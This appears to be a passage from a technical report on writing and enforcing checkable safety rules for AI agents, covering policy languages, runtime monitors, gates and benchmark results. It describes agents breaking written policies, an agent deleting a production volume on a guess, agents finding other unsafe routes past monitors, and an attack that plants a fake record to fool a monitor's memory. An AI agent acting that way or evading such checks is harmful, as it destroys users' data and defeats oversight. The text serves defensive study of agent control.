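Rule E also requires more than a limited undo window. With a 48-hour window like the one described on Railway's website, an agent that waits until hour 49 reaches a state with no way back. Rule E requires a way back from that state too, so the company could not let the relevant backups expire while the task lasts. A company that wants only an undo window needs a different formula.

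The word "start" also needs a careful definition. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action reversible if an exact inverse exists, and compensable if some other action can produce an acceptable state. Rule E requires exact restoration. But *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that restoring an old copy of a file can erase a colleague's later work, and that people may remember a public message after it is deleted. The company would probably limit "start" to the data that the agent changed, and accept that the rule doesn't cover what people have read in the meantime.

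### Correct changes and probability bounds

None of the six rules requires the agent's changes to be correct. Suppose it migrates customer records to a new table and loses every tenth row. It has deleted no volume, and the company could restore the old table if anybody noticed the loss.

To rule this out, the company can state a precondition and a postcondition. The precondition might be that every row has a unique key and that nobody else writes to the table during the migration. The postcondition might be that each old row has exactly one counterpart in the new table, with the same key and contents, and that the new table has no other rows. Comparing row counts would be easier, but it would miss a lost row if the agent had also duplicated another. Partial correctness means that if the precondition holds at the start and the migration finishes, the postcondition holds at the end. This is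 a safety property, and a migration that hangs forever satisfies it. Total correctness also requires the migration to finish, which is a liveness property.

A company that can't promise that its agent will never break rule A might instead promise, for example, that the probability of breaking it is at most one in a million per task. Because the bound is per task, an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day could still break the rule an average of three to four times a year. The company also has to say whether the bound covers tickets that an attacker writes.

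One violation disproves "never", but no finite set of observations can disprove "at most one in a million". Observations can only make such a bound on the failure rate more or less believable, as in the calculation that called for three million trials. The average response time in Clarkson and Schneider is similar, because enough fast runs could always make up for any number of slow ones.

### Obeying the rules and doing the job badly

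An agent that does nothing satisfies all six rules. It deletes no volumes, makes no writes that the tickets' contents could affect, and opens no incidents to resolve. Ray notes that refusing an action is always a safe default for a safety property.

A busy agent can also obey the rules and be useless. It could remove a database index and make the accounting software very slow, or double the size of every volume and run up a large bill. It could mark incidents as resolved without fixing anything, which would satisfy rule F unless the company defines "resolved" by a test of the repaired system. A rule against each of these would help, but the company would have to anticipate them.

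In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) favour the safe success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes both correctly and without breaking a rule. In one study they reviewed, based on τ-bench, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to act. Dantas and colleagues caution that this finding needs replication, but it is still a good reason to distrust a figure for blocked actions reported without one for completed tasks.

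### What each kind of property requires

| Kind of property | What a checker must know | What the property leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant (A) | The current request, and which volumes belong to production | Other damage, such as emptying a production table without deleting its volume |
| Temporal rule (B) | The earlier steps, and whether the snapshot finished | Whether the snapshot is recent and usable |
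| Numerical cap (C) | A count that covers every copy of the agent, and the correct time | Which five volumes the agent deletes |
| Noninterference (D) | What the agent would write if the untrusted text were different | Harmful writes that come from trusted instructions or the model's own mistakes |
| Recoverability (E) | Every state the agent can reach, and the ways back from each | Whether anybody notices the damage and restores the data, and what customers suffer meanwhile |
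| Liveness (F) | Why the system must eventually make progress | How long it takes |
| Correctness of a change | The data before and after, and a definition of the right result | Anything the definition omits, such as speed |
| Probability bound | Which tasks the agent will meet, and how often it fails on them | Which tasks fail, and how badly |

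## Turning intentions into rules a machine can check

Rules A to F are already almost formulas. Most companies start from something looser, such as "do not delete customer data without sign-off" in an operations manual. A new employee can follow that rule by asking a colleague about unclear cases. A program that checks an agent's requests applies the rule exactly as written, so whoever writes it has to settle the unclear cases beforehand, and can easily settle some of them without noticing.

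### What the sentence leaves open

Suppose the company with the accounting software wants its maintenance agent to obey a rule about "customer data". The term surely includes the production database. It may also include backups, error logs with customers' names in them, and a test volume where a developer once copied real invoices. A program can only identify customer data by its labels, and probably nobody labelled the test volume.

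The word "delete" is just as unclear. The agent can delete a volume, but it can also empty a table, overwrite rows or shorten the time for which the company keeps backups. The accounting software also routinely deletes customer data for good reasons, such as when a customer discards a draft invoice.

A rule that requires "sign-off" has to define who may give it and what it covers. The words "approved by the manager" in a support ticket should not count, and neither should the agent's own statement that it has permission. It is less obvious whether one approval covers several actions. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured how often an agent broke a simulated airline's written policy, which requires customers to confirm changes. The agent broke the policy in 66.3% of its changes if each change needs its own confirmation, and in 36.8% if one "yes" covers everything the agent has just announced.

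The sentence also doesn't say how long a sign-off lasts. Here are three ways to make it precise:

| Translation | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The agent may delete a volume if a supervisor has approved a deletion in the past 24 hours | The supervisor approves deleting a test volume, and the agent then deletes the production volume |
| The agent may delete a volume if a supervisor has ever approved deleting that volume | The supervisor approved in March, when the volume was empty, and the agent deletes it in September with customers' invoices on it |
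| The agent may not run any command that removes or overwrites data unless a supervisor has approved that command in the past ten minutes | Nobody is awake at 3 a.m. to approve clearing temporary files, so the disk fills up and the accounting software stops |

Each could pass as a fair paraphrase of the original, but the first two mention only volumes, so they let the agent empty every table without asking anyone.

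### Languages for permissions and history

Cedar is an open-source permission language from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. A Cedar rule permits or forbids an action by some user or program on some resource, under conditions. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and a "forbid" always overrides a "permit". This rule lets the agent delete two test volumes:

```
permit (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"delete_volume", resource)
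when { ["vol-17", "vol-18"].contains(context.input.volume_id) };
```

A volume's identifier is safer to check than the request's "environment" field, although a rule permitting deletion whenever that field equals "staging" would be more natural. The model fills in that field, and the agent at PocketOS had only guessed that its volume belonged to staging. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* distinguishes facts in the user's login token, which the model cannot alter, from the arguments of a tool call, which come from the model. The identifier is also an argument, but it determines which volume the tool will delete, even if the model is mistaken about that volume.

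Cedar has no loops and no memory, so it gives the same answer to the same request every time, and programs can analyse its rules mathematically. The lack of memory also means that Cedar cannot look back for an earlier sign-off. AWS released Dogwood, which extends Cedar with conditions about the past, in August 2026. In Dogwood the company could write:

```
forbid (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"delete_volume", resource)
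unless temporal {
  formerly within 1h AgentCore::Action::"request_approval"::response {
    input.volume_id: context.input.volume_id,
    output.approved: true
  }
};
```

The line with the two volume identifiers requires the approval to be for the same volume, which fixes the first translation in the table. The one-hour window mostly fixes the second, but someone could still move invoices onto the volume within that hour.

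As with rule C, whoever writes a cap has to choose whether it counts attempts or successes. In Dogwood, they do this by writing "request" for attempts or "response" for successes. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) gives the example of a $5,000 cap and three simultaneous $2,000 transfers. The cap stops the third transfer if the rule uses "request", but lets all three through if it uses "response". For approvals, "response" is the safe choice, because "request" would count approvals that were asked for but not given.

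Dogwood allows conditions about the past, but Cedar's analysis tools do not work on them, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a condition in AWS's hosted version can cover at most the last 24 hours and only one session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. The count for a limit of five deletions a day would therefore reset to zero whenever the caller opened a new session.

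### Rules for agents and conditions on tools

Researchers have also designed rule languages specifically for agents. An AgentSpec rule names an event, some conditions and a response. In outline, the company's rule would be "when the agent requests delete_volume, if the volume holds customer data, ask a supervisor." Progent's rules put conditions on a tool's name and arguments, for instance allowing delete_volume only if the identifier is vol-17 or vol-18. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that the conditions available to such a language determine which requirements it can express. For the AgentSpec rule to work, somebody has to write the code that decides whether a volume holds customer data.

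Another approach is to attach preconditions and postconditions, like those for the database migration, to the tool itself. In a database, the precondition can be part of the command that makes the change:

```
UPDATE volumes SET marked_for_deletion = true
WHERE id = 17 AND holds_customer_data = false;
```

The database checks the last line when it writes. If a developer moves invoices onto volume 17 after the agent last looked, and the record reflects this, the command changes nothing. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) used such conditions for sixteen infrastructure operations. They note that a condition can check only the row the command modifies. If the approval is stored in another system, the two systems have to coordinate. Otherwise, a supervisor could revoke the approval just before the write, and the write would still go through.

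A postcondition for a deletion might be that every other volume still exists and that the snapshot opens. It can catch mistakes nobody anticipated when writing the precondition, but only after the tool has acted, so it is most useful when the company can still undo the action.

### Who writes the rules

The platform, the deploying company and the user each know something the others don't. Railway knows what its volumeDelete command does, PocketOS knows which volumes it could lose without serious harm, and the developer using the agent knows the current task. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* allows an authorized user, an administrator or the application's developer to set the policy, but requires that outside content never be able to widen what the policy permits.

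The same paper explains why one permanent policy fits agents badly. An Android app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list its permissions once. An agent gets a new task each time, so a permanent policy has to allow whatever any task might require. An agent asked to tidy log files can then also delete volumes. A separate policy for each task would remove that permission, but nobody wants to write one by hand for a ten-minute task.

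Some research systems have a model write the policy. Progent generates a policy from the user's request and updates it during the task. Conseca generates one using only context that its designers have marked as trusted. The model may write a bad policy, and if it reads untrusted text while doing so, an attacker can use that text to try to influence the policy.

A request can also contain too little information. In Yu and colleagues' tests on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, Progent reduced the attackers' success rate from 46.5% to 5.6%. Twelve of the sixteen attacks that still worked involved two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the account. A policy based on that request could not specify the right account, so it allowed a payment to the attacker's account.

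A fixed rule in NOMOS allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid before. The rule stopped every payment to the attacker, but it also blocked payment of a legitimate bill because the account number appeared only in the bill. Without any attack, the agent completed 79.2% of tasks with no defence, 70.8% with NOMOS and 62.5% with Progent. With only 16 tasks, the difference between NOMOS and Progent could be due to chance.

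The comparison may favor NOMOS, because its developers wrote the bank's policy and revised it after seeing how it affected ordinary tasks, while a fairly small open model wrote Progent's policies in this test. Progent's own developers report that with generated policies, attacks succeed only 1% of the time and the share of tasks completed falls by three percentage points.

It is probably safest for the company to write fixed outer limits and let a model only narrow them for each task. A bad task policy could then block useful work or leave the agent with a power the task doesn't need, but it could not grant anything the company had ruled out. Progent partly does this by requiring approval before a policy expands.

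### Products that translate plain language

AWS sells a policy service for agents as part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running them. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each request. The service became generally available in March 2026 (AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026)). Customers can write rules in ordinary English, which the service converts into Cedar. It has also supported Dogwood since August.

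AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a service that converts natural-language documents into Dogwood policies. The service splits a document into single rules and sets aside those that Dogwood cannot express. A language model translates the rest, using a list of the agent's tools and their arguments. A compiler then checks the syntax and names, and the model tries again if the compiler finds errors.

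The same guide shows the translator filling gaps in the written instructions. One sentence caps the total transferred in 12 hours at $50,000 but leaves unclear whether failed transfers count. The generated rule counts every attempt. This is safer for the bank, but a customer whose transfers keep failing could use up the limit without moving any money. AWS advises authors to specify whether they mean attempts or outcomes, the time window, and whose actions count toward a limit.

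Some instructions cannot be translated into rules a machine can check. "Act in the customer's best financial interest" contains no condition a program can test. A rule to redact a Social Security number before saving a note also fails, because a policy engine can refuse a request but cannot rewrite it. Dogwood cannot express rules that depend on weekends or bank holidays.

A newer AWS service, Greenlight, has been in preview since December 2026. According to *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026), a language model drafts rules from a company's procedures, security standards and records of tool calls. Automated reasoning then checks for conflicts and for routes to resources outside the agent's approved access. AWS promotes Greenlight as a way to write rules in plain language and enforce them (Millward, 2026, *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners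 A Go At AI Agent Governance*). But AWS's guide to Dogwood warns that validation doesn't confirm that a rule matches what its author meant, and leaves that judgement to the document's owner. Nothing in the description of Greenlight suggests that it solves this problem.

Outside AWS, NVIDIA is adopting Cedar for OpenShell, its sandbox for agents, partly because programs can reliably compare two Cedar policies (Raman, 2026, *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*).

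### NOMOS, a compiler for written policies

NOMOS turns a policy document into a gate that checks tool calls without using a model. Its developers also measured what goes wrong during the conversion, so their account is more informative than most product descriptions.

An ordinary program first splits the document into clauses. A language model then matches each clause to tools and to conditions from a fixed list that people have prepared. The model does this five times, and a rule is kept only if most attempts produce it. Next, a program checks each remaining rule against the tools' descriptions and repairs or rejects defective ones. The last step writes out the final rules, each with the sentence it came from.

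For "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", the model proposes a rule that forbids the flight-change tool when the cabin is basic economy. The checking program confirms that the condition is on the list, that the tool exists and takes the reservation number the condition needs, and that no other rule requires the opposite.

Many candidates fail such checks. Structural defects affected 37% of the 79 candidates for the airline policy and 13% of the 53 for a retail policy. The retail policy says to authenticate the customer first, but one candidate blocked every tool until authentication, including the two that perform it, so no conversation could have got past that step. Another candidate required the customer's confirmation just to look up a flight. A much larger model made some of the same kinds of mistakes, including an authentication rule that would have blocked all 14 airline tools.

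One error passed all the structural checks. A telecom policy says to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request, but the compiler produced a rule that forbade sending one while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying recorded conversations in which the agent had succeeded without the gate, and found that the rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests.

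With the finished rules, the share of changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer, as measured by a separate set of handwritten rules. Of the retailer's 40 remaining violations, 21 were of two clauses that the compiled rules had left out. The structural checks could not have found these omissions because they examine only existing rules. They also examine rules mostly one at a time, so two rules can each pass and still block each other.

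### How accurate is machine translation?

*Planetarium* (2024) is a benchmark that tests how well models translate descriptions of planning problems into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL problem lists the objects, the starting state and the goal, and a planning program then looks for steps that lead from the starting state to the goal. Of the translations by OpenAI's GPT-4o, 94.4% looked valid, but only 24.8% were correct in meaning. Dantas and colleagues give a range of 24.8% to 34.2% for this benchmark and conclude that specification is the bottleneck in making agents safe.

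These numbers are weak evidence of what current models can do, because the benchmark dates from July 2024, GPT-4o is several generations old, and the problems come from three toy worlds, such as stacking blocks. Describing a planning problem is also a different task from writing a permission. The large gap between looking valid and being correct is still a useful warning, since a compiler can check only whether the output looks valid. The gap also remains hard to measure. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) could compare meanings only in the toy worlds that *Planetarium* supports, and compared structure instead in three others, including logistics.

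Newer results on access rules are better but vary widely by model. *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026) tested recent models on help-desk requests to change who can reach what in a small network. Accuracy ranged from 24.2% to 96.9%, and several models were nearly perfect on requests that needed no context. For AgentSpec, Yu and colleagues cite 95.56% precision and 70.96% recall for rules that a language model wrote for robots and similar agents. The rules were usually right when they flagged something, but they missed about 29% of what they should have flagged.

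Even at 96.9% accuracy, a company that translated 200 sentences could expect about six wrong rules. A wrong rule gives a wrong answer every time the relevant case comes up, whereas a model that misreads an instruction may do so only occasionally. But a rule stays the same until somebody changes it, so a reviewer has a chance to find the mistake before the agent runs.

### Testing a specification

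Programs can find some mistakes in rules by logic alone. Cedar's analysis tool turns rules into formulas and looks for requests that satisfy them. In an AWS example, a refund rule requires a customer to be both a gold and a platinum member. No request can meet both conditions, so the rule never applies, and its author presumably meant "or". The tool also finds rules that always apply, and "permit" rules that a broader "forbid" always overrides.

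It can also compare two versions of a policy. In one of AWS's examples, an author adds a condition to an exception that blocks discounts on limited-edition products. The condition narrows the exception, so the new policy allows more discounts than before, even though the edit looks like a restriction. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) builds a similar check for contradictions into the translation loop, so the model has to revise a faulty draft.

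Logical analysis cannot show whether a rule matches the facts. If a rule protects volumes labelled "prod" and the company's labels say "production", the analysis will not flag the mismatch, because a request could in principle contain "prod". Running the rule on last month's log would show that it never applied. The company should also keep traces of known disasters, such as a deletion like the one at PocketOS, and confirm that the rules would refuse the destructive request. Traces of ordinary work test for the opposite error, refusing legitimate requests, as in the telecom example. Greenlight supports a version of this replay by showing which recorded calls a proposed change would block. A replay becomes less informative after the first refusal, because a live agent would then try something else.

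Engineers can check how good their tests are by deliberately damaging the specification, a method called mutation testing. If someone deletes the approval requirement and every test still passes, no test was checking approvals. Zheng and colleagues did something similar with their conditions on infrastructure operations. In simulation, the full conditions allowed no unsafe writes. For three of the four small models they tested, removing the authorization clause made 8.3% of decisions unsafe, removing the operational precondition made 6.8% unsafe, and removing the check for duplicate actions made 4.2% unsafe. But when the team added five hazards that the conditions weren't meant to cover, the full conditions stopped none of them in a real database.

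Another method is to translate each rule back into English and compare it with the original sentence. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) uses a second model call to make the comparison and sends doubtful cases to a person. This check found 26 of 31 errors while sending 10.5% of sentences to review. It would probably catch the first translation of the sign-off rule, since "a supervisor has approved a deletion" is clearly weaker than "a supervisor has approved this deletion".

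Translating the rules back would be less likely to reveal that the agent can still empty a table, because no rule mentions tables. To find that gap, somebody has to go through the agent's tools one by one and check whether each could destroy customer data.

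## Checking each action before it runs

Once the company has written its rules, a reference monitor has to apply them to each request before it takes effect. The procedure is simple enough to run by hand, but it is harder to tell which rules the monitor can enforce and whether an agent it blocks will still finish its work.

### The procedure, step by step

The monitor could reread the agent's whole log before every decision, but a short summary is usually enough. For rule B (take a snapshot before deleting), it needs the set S of volumes that have a finished snapshot. For rule C (at most five deletions a day), it needs the number n of deletions it has allowed since midnight. When the agent proposes a call, the monitor does the following:

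1. It reads the tool's name and arguments, and looks up any other facts the rules need, such as the date.
2. It works out what S and n would become if the call went ahead.
3. If the result would break a rule, it refuses the call and leaves S and n as they were.
4. Otherwise it passes the call to the tool and updates its records.

Suppose the agent has already deleted three volumes today, and volumes 17, 18 and 19 have no snapshots. The table shows S and n as each new call arrives:

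| Proposed call | S | n | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete(17) | empty | 3 | Block, because 17 has no snapshot |
| snapshot(17) | empty | 3 | Allow |
| delete(17) | {17} | 3 | Allow |
| snapshot(18) | {17} | 4 | Allow |
| delete(18) | {17, 18} | 4 | Allow |
| snapshot(19) | {17, 18} | 5 | Allow |
| delete(19) | {17, 18, 19} | 5 | Block, because this would be the sixth deletion |

The monitor raises n as soon as it allows a deletion, but it adds a volume to S only when the storage service reports that the snapshot has finished. If it added the volume when the snapshot started, the agent could delete the volume while the snapshot was still running. The monitor also has to handle deletions one at a time. If two copies of the agent each propose a deletion when n is 4, and the monitor reads n for both before raising it, it allows both, for a total of six deletions that day.

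Instead of refusing the first call, the monitor could substitute snapshot(17) for it. It would have to tell the agent about the change, or the agent would carry on as if the volume were gone. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a more careful substitution, in which the software looks for an edit to the agent's own call that keeps the user's intent, and proves that the rules permit the edited call. The guard in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) leaves the correction to the agent. It explains what is wrong, such as a missing required argument, and lets the agent retry a limited number of times. If those attempts fail, it blocks the call permanently and sends the history to a person.

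### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Ray calls a monitor of this kind a gate and requires it to be both sound and transparent. A sound gate never lets through actions that break the policy, whatever the agent proposes. A transparent gate never blocks or alters anything as long as the agent's proposals comply. Soundness alone is easy to achieve by blocking everything, and transparency alone by allowing everything, so the difficulty is in achieving both.

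The main theorem is that a gate can achieve both exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate can recognise the policy's good prefixes. A good prefix is the beginning of a trace that could still continue without breaking the policy. The policy must also permit at least one trace. Fred Schneider proved in 2000 that monitors watching a running program can enforce only safety properties. Ray adapts this result to gates that must decide before an irreversible action, and to actions that carry arbitrary data such as names and amounts.

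One half of the proof is essentially the procedure above. If the gate can recognise good prefixes, it blocks any call that would turn a good prefix into a bad one. A trace can violate a safety property only through such a call, so the gate is sound. A compliant agent never proposes such a call, so the gate is also transparent.

For the other half, suppose the policy is not a safety property. Then it forbids some endless trace even though every finite beginning of that trace can be extended to a permitted one. If the agent proposes the actions of the forbidden trace one by one, the actions so far always match the start of some permitted trace. A transparent gate must therefore allow each action, so it allows the whole forbidden trace.

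Ray's example is a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. If the gate allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, and nobody can take the money back. If the gate blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that would have confirmed. An older design, the edit automaton, holds the payment until the confirmation arrives and then releases both. This works only if the payment can wait, and an agent that confirms only after seeing the payment's result would wait forever. A company with this problem should probably require the confirmation first, which gives a rule of the same form as B.

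Rule F requires the agent to eventually resolve every incident. It has the same form as pay-then-confirm, so no gate can enforce it. A gate can enforce rules A, B and C if it gets correct answers to factual questions, such as which volumes belong to production. If a fallible judge supplies those answers, for example when deciding whether an email contains personal information, the theorem no longer applies.

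### Rules that are easy to enforce and hard to analyse

Cedar's analysis tool can find rules that never apply, which is easier because Cedar has no memory. Ray shows that this check can become impossible for rules with memory.

A rule language with two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero can imitate any computer program, using the counters as memory. Somebody could then write a rule that runs a program one step at a time and blocks the agent if the program halts. No tool can reliably predict whether such a rule will ever block anything, because no method can determine for every program whether it halts. The gate can still enforce the rule, because it only has to carry out the next step.

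Ray also describes a more limited class of rules that a program can always analyse. These rules use counters that only go up, and they compare each counter with a fixed number, never with another counter. Each recipient, volume or day can have its own counter.

Two simplifications make the analysis possible. With a cap of five, the analysis can treat all counter values above five as the same, because they all exceed the cap. It also needs to consider only one recipient, because one recipient's payments don't affect another's count, so any violation that could occur with thousands of recipients could also occur with one. The problem is then in PSPACE, so the memory required grows only polynomially with the size of the rules, though the worst case could still take a very long time.

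This class covers spending caps for each recipient, a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access, and a requirement to authenticate before access. Rules B and C also fit, using a yes-or-no record for each volume and a counter for each day, although a trusted clock has to supply the day. A rule that total refunds must never exceed total payments falls outside the class because it compares two counters. Ray notes that the caps, quotas and rate limits people deploy use counters that only go up.

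### Agent-C

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks a call while it is being generated, whereas an ordinary monitor waits until the call is finished. Its rule language has terms such as "before", "after" and "for all". Under one rule for an online shop, the agent may look up an order only if it has already successfully identified the user by email and the order belongs to that user. The trace may not show who owns the order, so Agent-C finds out through read-only functions that the tools' developers supply.

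Agent-C combines the rules, the trace so far and the proposed call into one logical formula and passes it to Z3, a program that determines whether a formula can be true. The formula can be true only if some continuation of the trace would satisfy the rules. Agent-C discards the call unless Z3 finds that the formula can be true. With an open model, it can then restart generation from the point where the tool's name began. Commercial models don't expose the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to request a whole new response. Going back works better. The small open model Qwen3-8B completed 42.1% of retail tasks this way and 36.5% with repeated requests. If every attempt fails, Agent-C records an error message for the model and takes no action.

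Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace complies with the rules, it still complies after Agent-C returns a tool call and that call is added, where "complies" means that some continuation could satisfy the rules. Agent-C therefore lets the agent open a file under a rule that every opened file must later be closed. If the agent then tries to finish without closing the file, Agent-C marks the session as ending in an error, but the file stays open, as one would expect from Ray's theorem.

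The proof assumes that no other process changes the tools' data. That is realistic in a benchmark but not at the accounting company, where customers and staff edit records all day. A condition inside the database command, like the one that guarded volume 17, would partly protect against such changes.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the retail and airline tasks in τ-bench. The first percentage in each cell is for the model alone and the second is for the model with Agent-C:

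| Model and domain | Runs that followed the policy | Runs that also completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% |

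They also wrote 17 tasks for each domain in which the user tries to get the agent to break the policy, for example by demanding a refund to a different account from the one used to pay. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did what the user wanted in 29% of the retail cases. No model did so in any case when Agent-C was used.

The 100% figures follow almost directly from the theorem, because Agent-C cannot return a call that breaks its rules. The right-hand column is more encouraging, since strict enforcement could easily have stopped agents from finishing tasks. Other rule systems did worse than Agent-C on retail tasks, although AgentSpec completed slightly more airline tasks with Qwen3-32B (38.7% against 35.8%). The checks also add time. Ordinary tasks with Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 seconds without any checks.

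### What the monitor needs to know about the past

For these tests, Kamath and colleagues had to add a tool solely to record the user's approval of an action. Without it, the trace would have contained no approval event for a rule to refer to. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) found that this problem is widespread.

The evaluation used recorded runs instead of running agents, and checked them with MonPoly, an existing monitor for rules about data and time. Some runs came from AgentDojo, and others from STAC, a collection of 483 attacks that spread the harm over several calls that each look ordinary. Five general rules required prior approval for deleting, switching off protections, making payments, sending data out, and changing devices or settings.

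The rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o. In about three quarters of those AgentDojo detections, a rule fired before the final harmful call. In the rest it fired at that call, which is still early enough if the monitor checks each call before it runs. But the rules also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs (36 of 123). They flagged 79.2% of harmless banking runs, because the agent's job there is to make payments.

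MonPoly applied the rules correctly, but none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an explicit approval, so every payment violated the rule "no payment without approval". Kekatos and colleagues point out that a list of risky verbs would have produced the same alarms. Better software for reading the logs would not help, because an AgentDojo user gives one instruction at the start and never gets a chance to approve anything. In τ-bench, where users answer the agent's proposals, 52.5% of the recorded runs contain permission before a change. AgentDojo and STAC also lack real timestamps, so nobody could use them to test rule C or a one-hour limit on approvals.

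Where the logs contain useful history, more specific rules can use it. One rule flagged a bank transfer only if the recipient had never appeared in the account's earlier records. Compared with flagging every payment, this rule reduced alarms on harmless banking runs from 44% to 24%, but it also reduced detection of attacks from 79.2% to 70.0%.

Attackers can write into this history, though. Kekatos and colleagues planted a single line, formatted like an account record, that named the attacker's account. The attacker then counted as a known recipient in 94% of the banking runs that the rule had flagged. They fixed this by trusting a recipient only if the name appeared in the result of a lookup that the agent had actually made. This stopped the planted line every time without changing detection or false alarms. An attacker who controls the tool that answers the lookup could still get through.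 Anything that feeds the monitor's memory is therefore part of the trusted computing base, which is easy to overlook when the monitor is a small program.

The team proposes recording twelve fields for each event in a trace, including the time, the source of the data, an identifier for any approval, and the state before and after. This would make logs much more useful for testing rules. But logs of runs in which nothing was blocked can't show how an agent behaves once a monitor starts refusing its calls. Ray proves this with two systems that behave identically until the first refusal, after which one ends safely and the other proposes a new violation.

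### Gates that raised the success rate

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) ran agents with the checks switched on. They used the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The booking tools in these tasks carry out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's written policy forbids. With the small model gpt-4o-mini, 78% of failures left the database in a wrong state without an error message to alert the agent or its operator.

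The team wrote four gates, short programs that read the proposed call and the database, then allow or refuse the call. One checks whether a booking is eligible for cancellation. The other three check baggage changes, forbid changes to the number of passengers, and require the agent to read a record before changing it. The gates give a reason when they refuse a call, and they never use a model.

The gates raised gpt-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. A second experiment with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks the agent would get right five times in a row rose from 8% to 26%. Most of the improvement came from tasks in which a gate refused a call. The gates also refused calls from the newer GPT-5.2, in 43 of 250 runs. Its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the team did not repeat that test.

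Refusing an agent's requests can help it succeed on τ²-bench, which compares the final database with the correct one. If the policy forbids a cancellation, the correct database still contains the booking, so blocking the cancellation directly prevents the failure. The agent may not have to do anything else. In one task, a user gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy doesn't allow. Agents with the gates passed all 16 attempts, while agents without them passed at most one in 16. The false information didn't affect the gate because the gate took the facts from the database.

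The gates varied greatly in accuracy. The cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, all correctly, while the baggage gate blocked 42, only two of them correctly. In a five-gate version of the suite, the cancellation gate was the only one whose removal lowered the success rate. Reddy and colleagues tested their gates on the same tasks they wrote them for, so the gain might be smaller on new tasks. In retail, where the tools already refuse most forbidden requests, the gates didn't help. Success went from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

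If one of these gates crashes, the call goes through. This suits an experiment, because a crash can't block legitimate work, but it means that the gates as built guarantee nothing. A company that wants a guarantee has to refuse the call when the gate fails and accept that a broken gate will stop the agent.

Even a correct refusal doesn't always help. In one task, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which found no permitted way forward and failed all five attempts.

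### The verifier tax

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, tried to measure how often this happens. Theirs is the study, mentioned earlier, in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions and agents still completed few tasks safely. To calculate the safe success rate for n runs, let Rᵢ be 1 if run i completes the task and 0 if not, and let Vᵢ be 1 if the run contains at least one violation and 0 if not. Then

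success rate = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ

safe success rate = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ(1 − Vᵢ)

If 25 of 100 runs complete the task but 20 of those break a rule, the success rate is 25% and the safe success rate is 5%.

The study covered 2,970 runs on the airline and retail tasks in τ-bench, with two fairly small open models. In one arrangement the model acted directly. In another, the same model played three parts in turn: it planned, proposed an action and then, as verifier, judged the proposal. A third arrangement also gave the verifier the domain's rules. The safe success rates were very low throughout:

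| Model and domain | No verifier | Verifier | Verifier with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 4.4% | 2.9% |

The 94% figure is for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, where the verifier caught 94.1% of the proposals that broke a rule. Agents hardly ever completed tasks safely, with or without a verifier, but where the verifier made a noticeable difference, it raised the rate of safe completion. The clearest drawback was extra computation. Runs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process.

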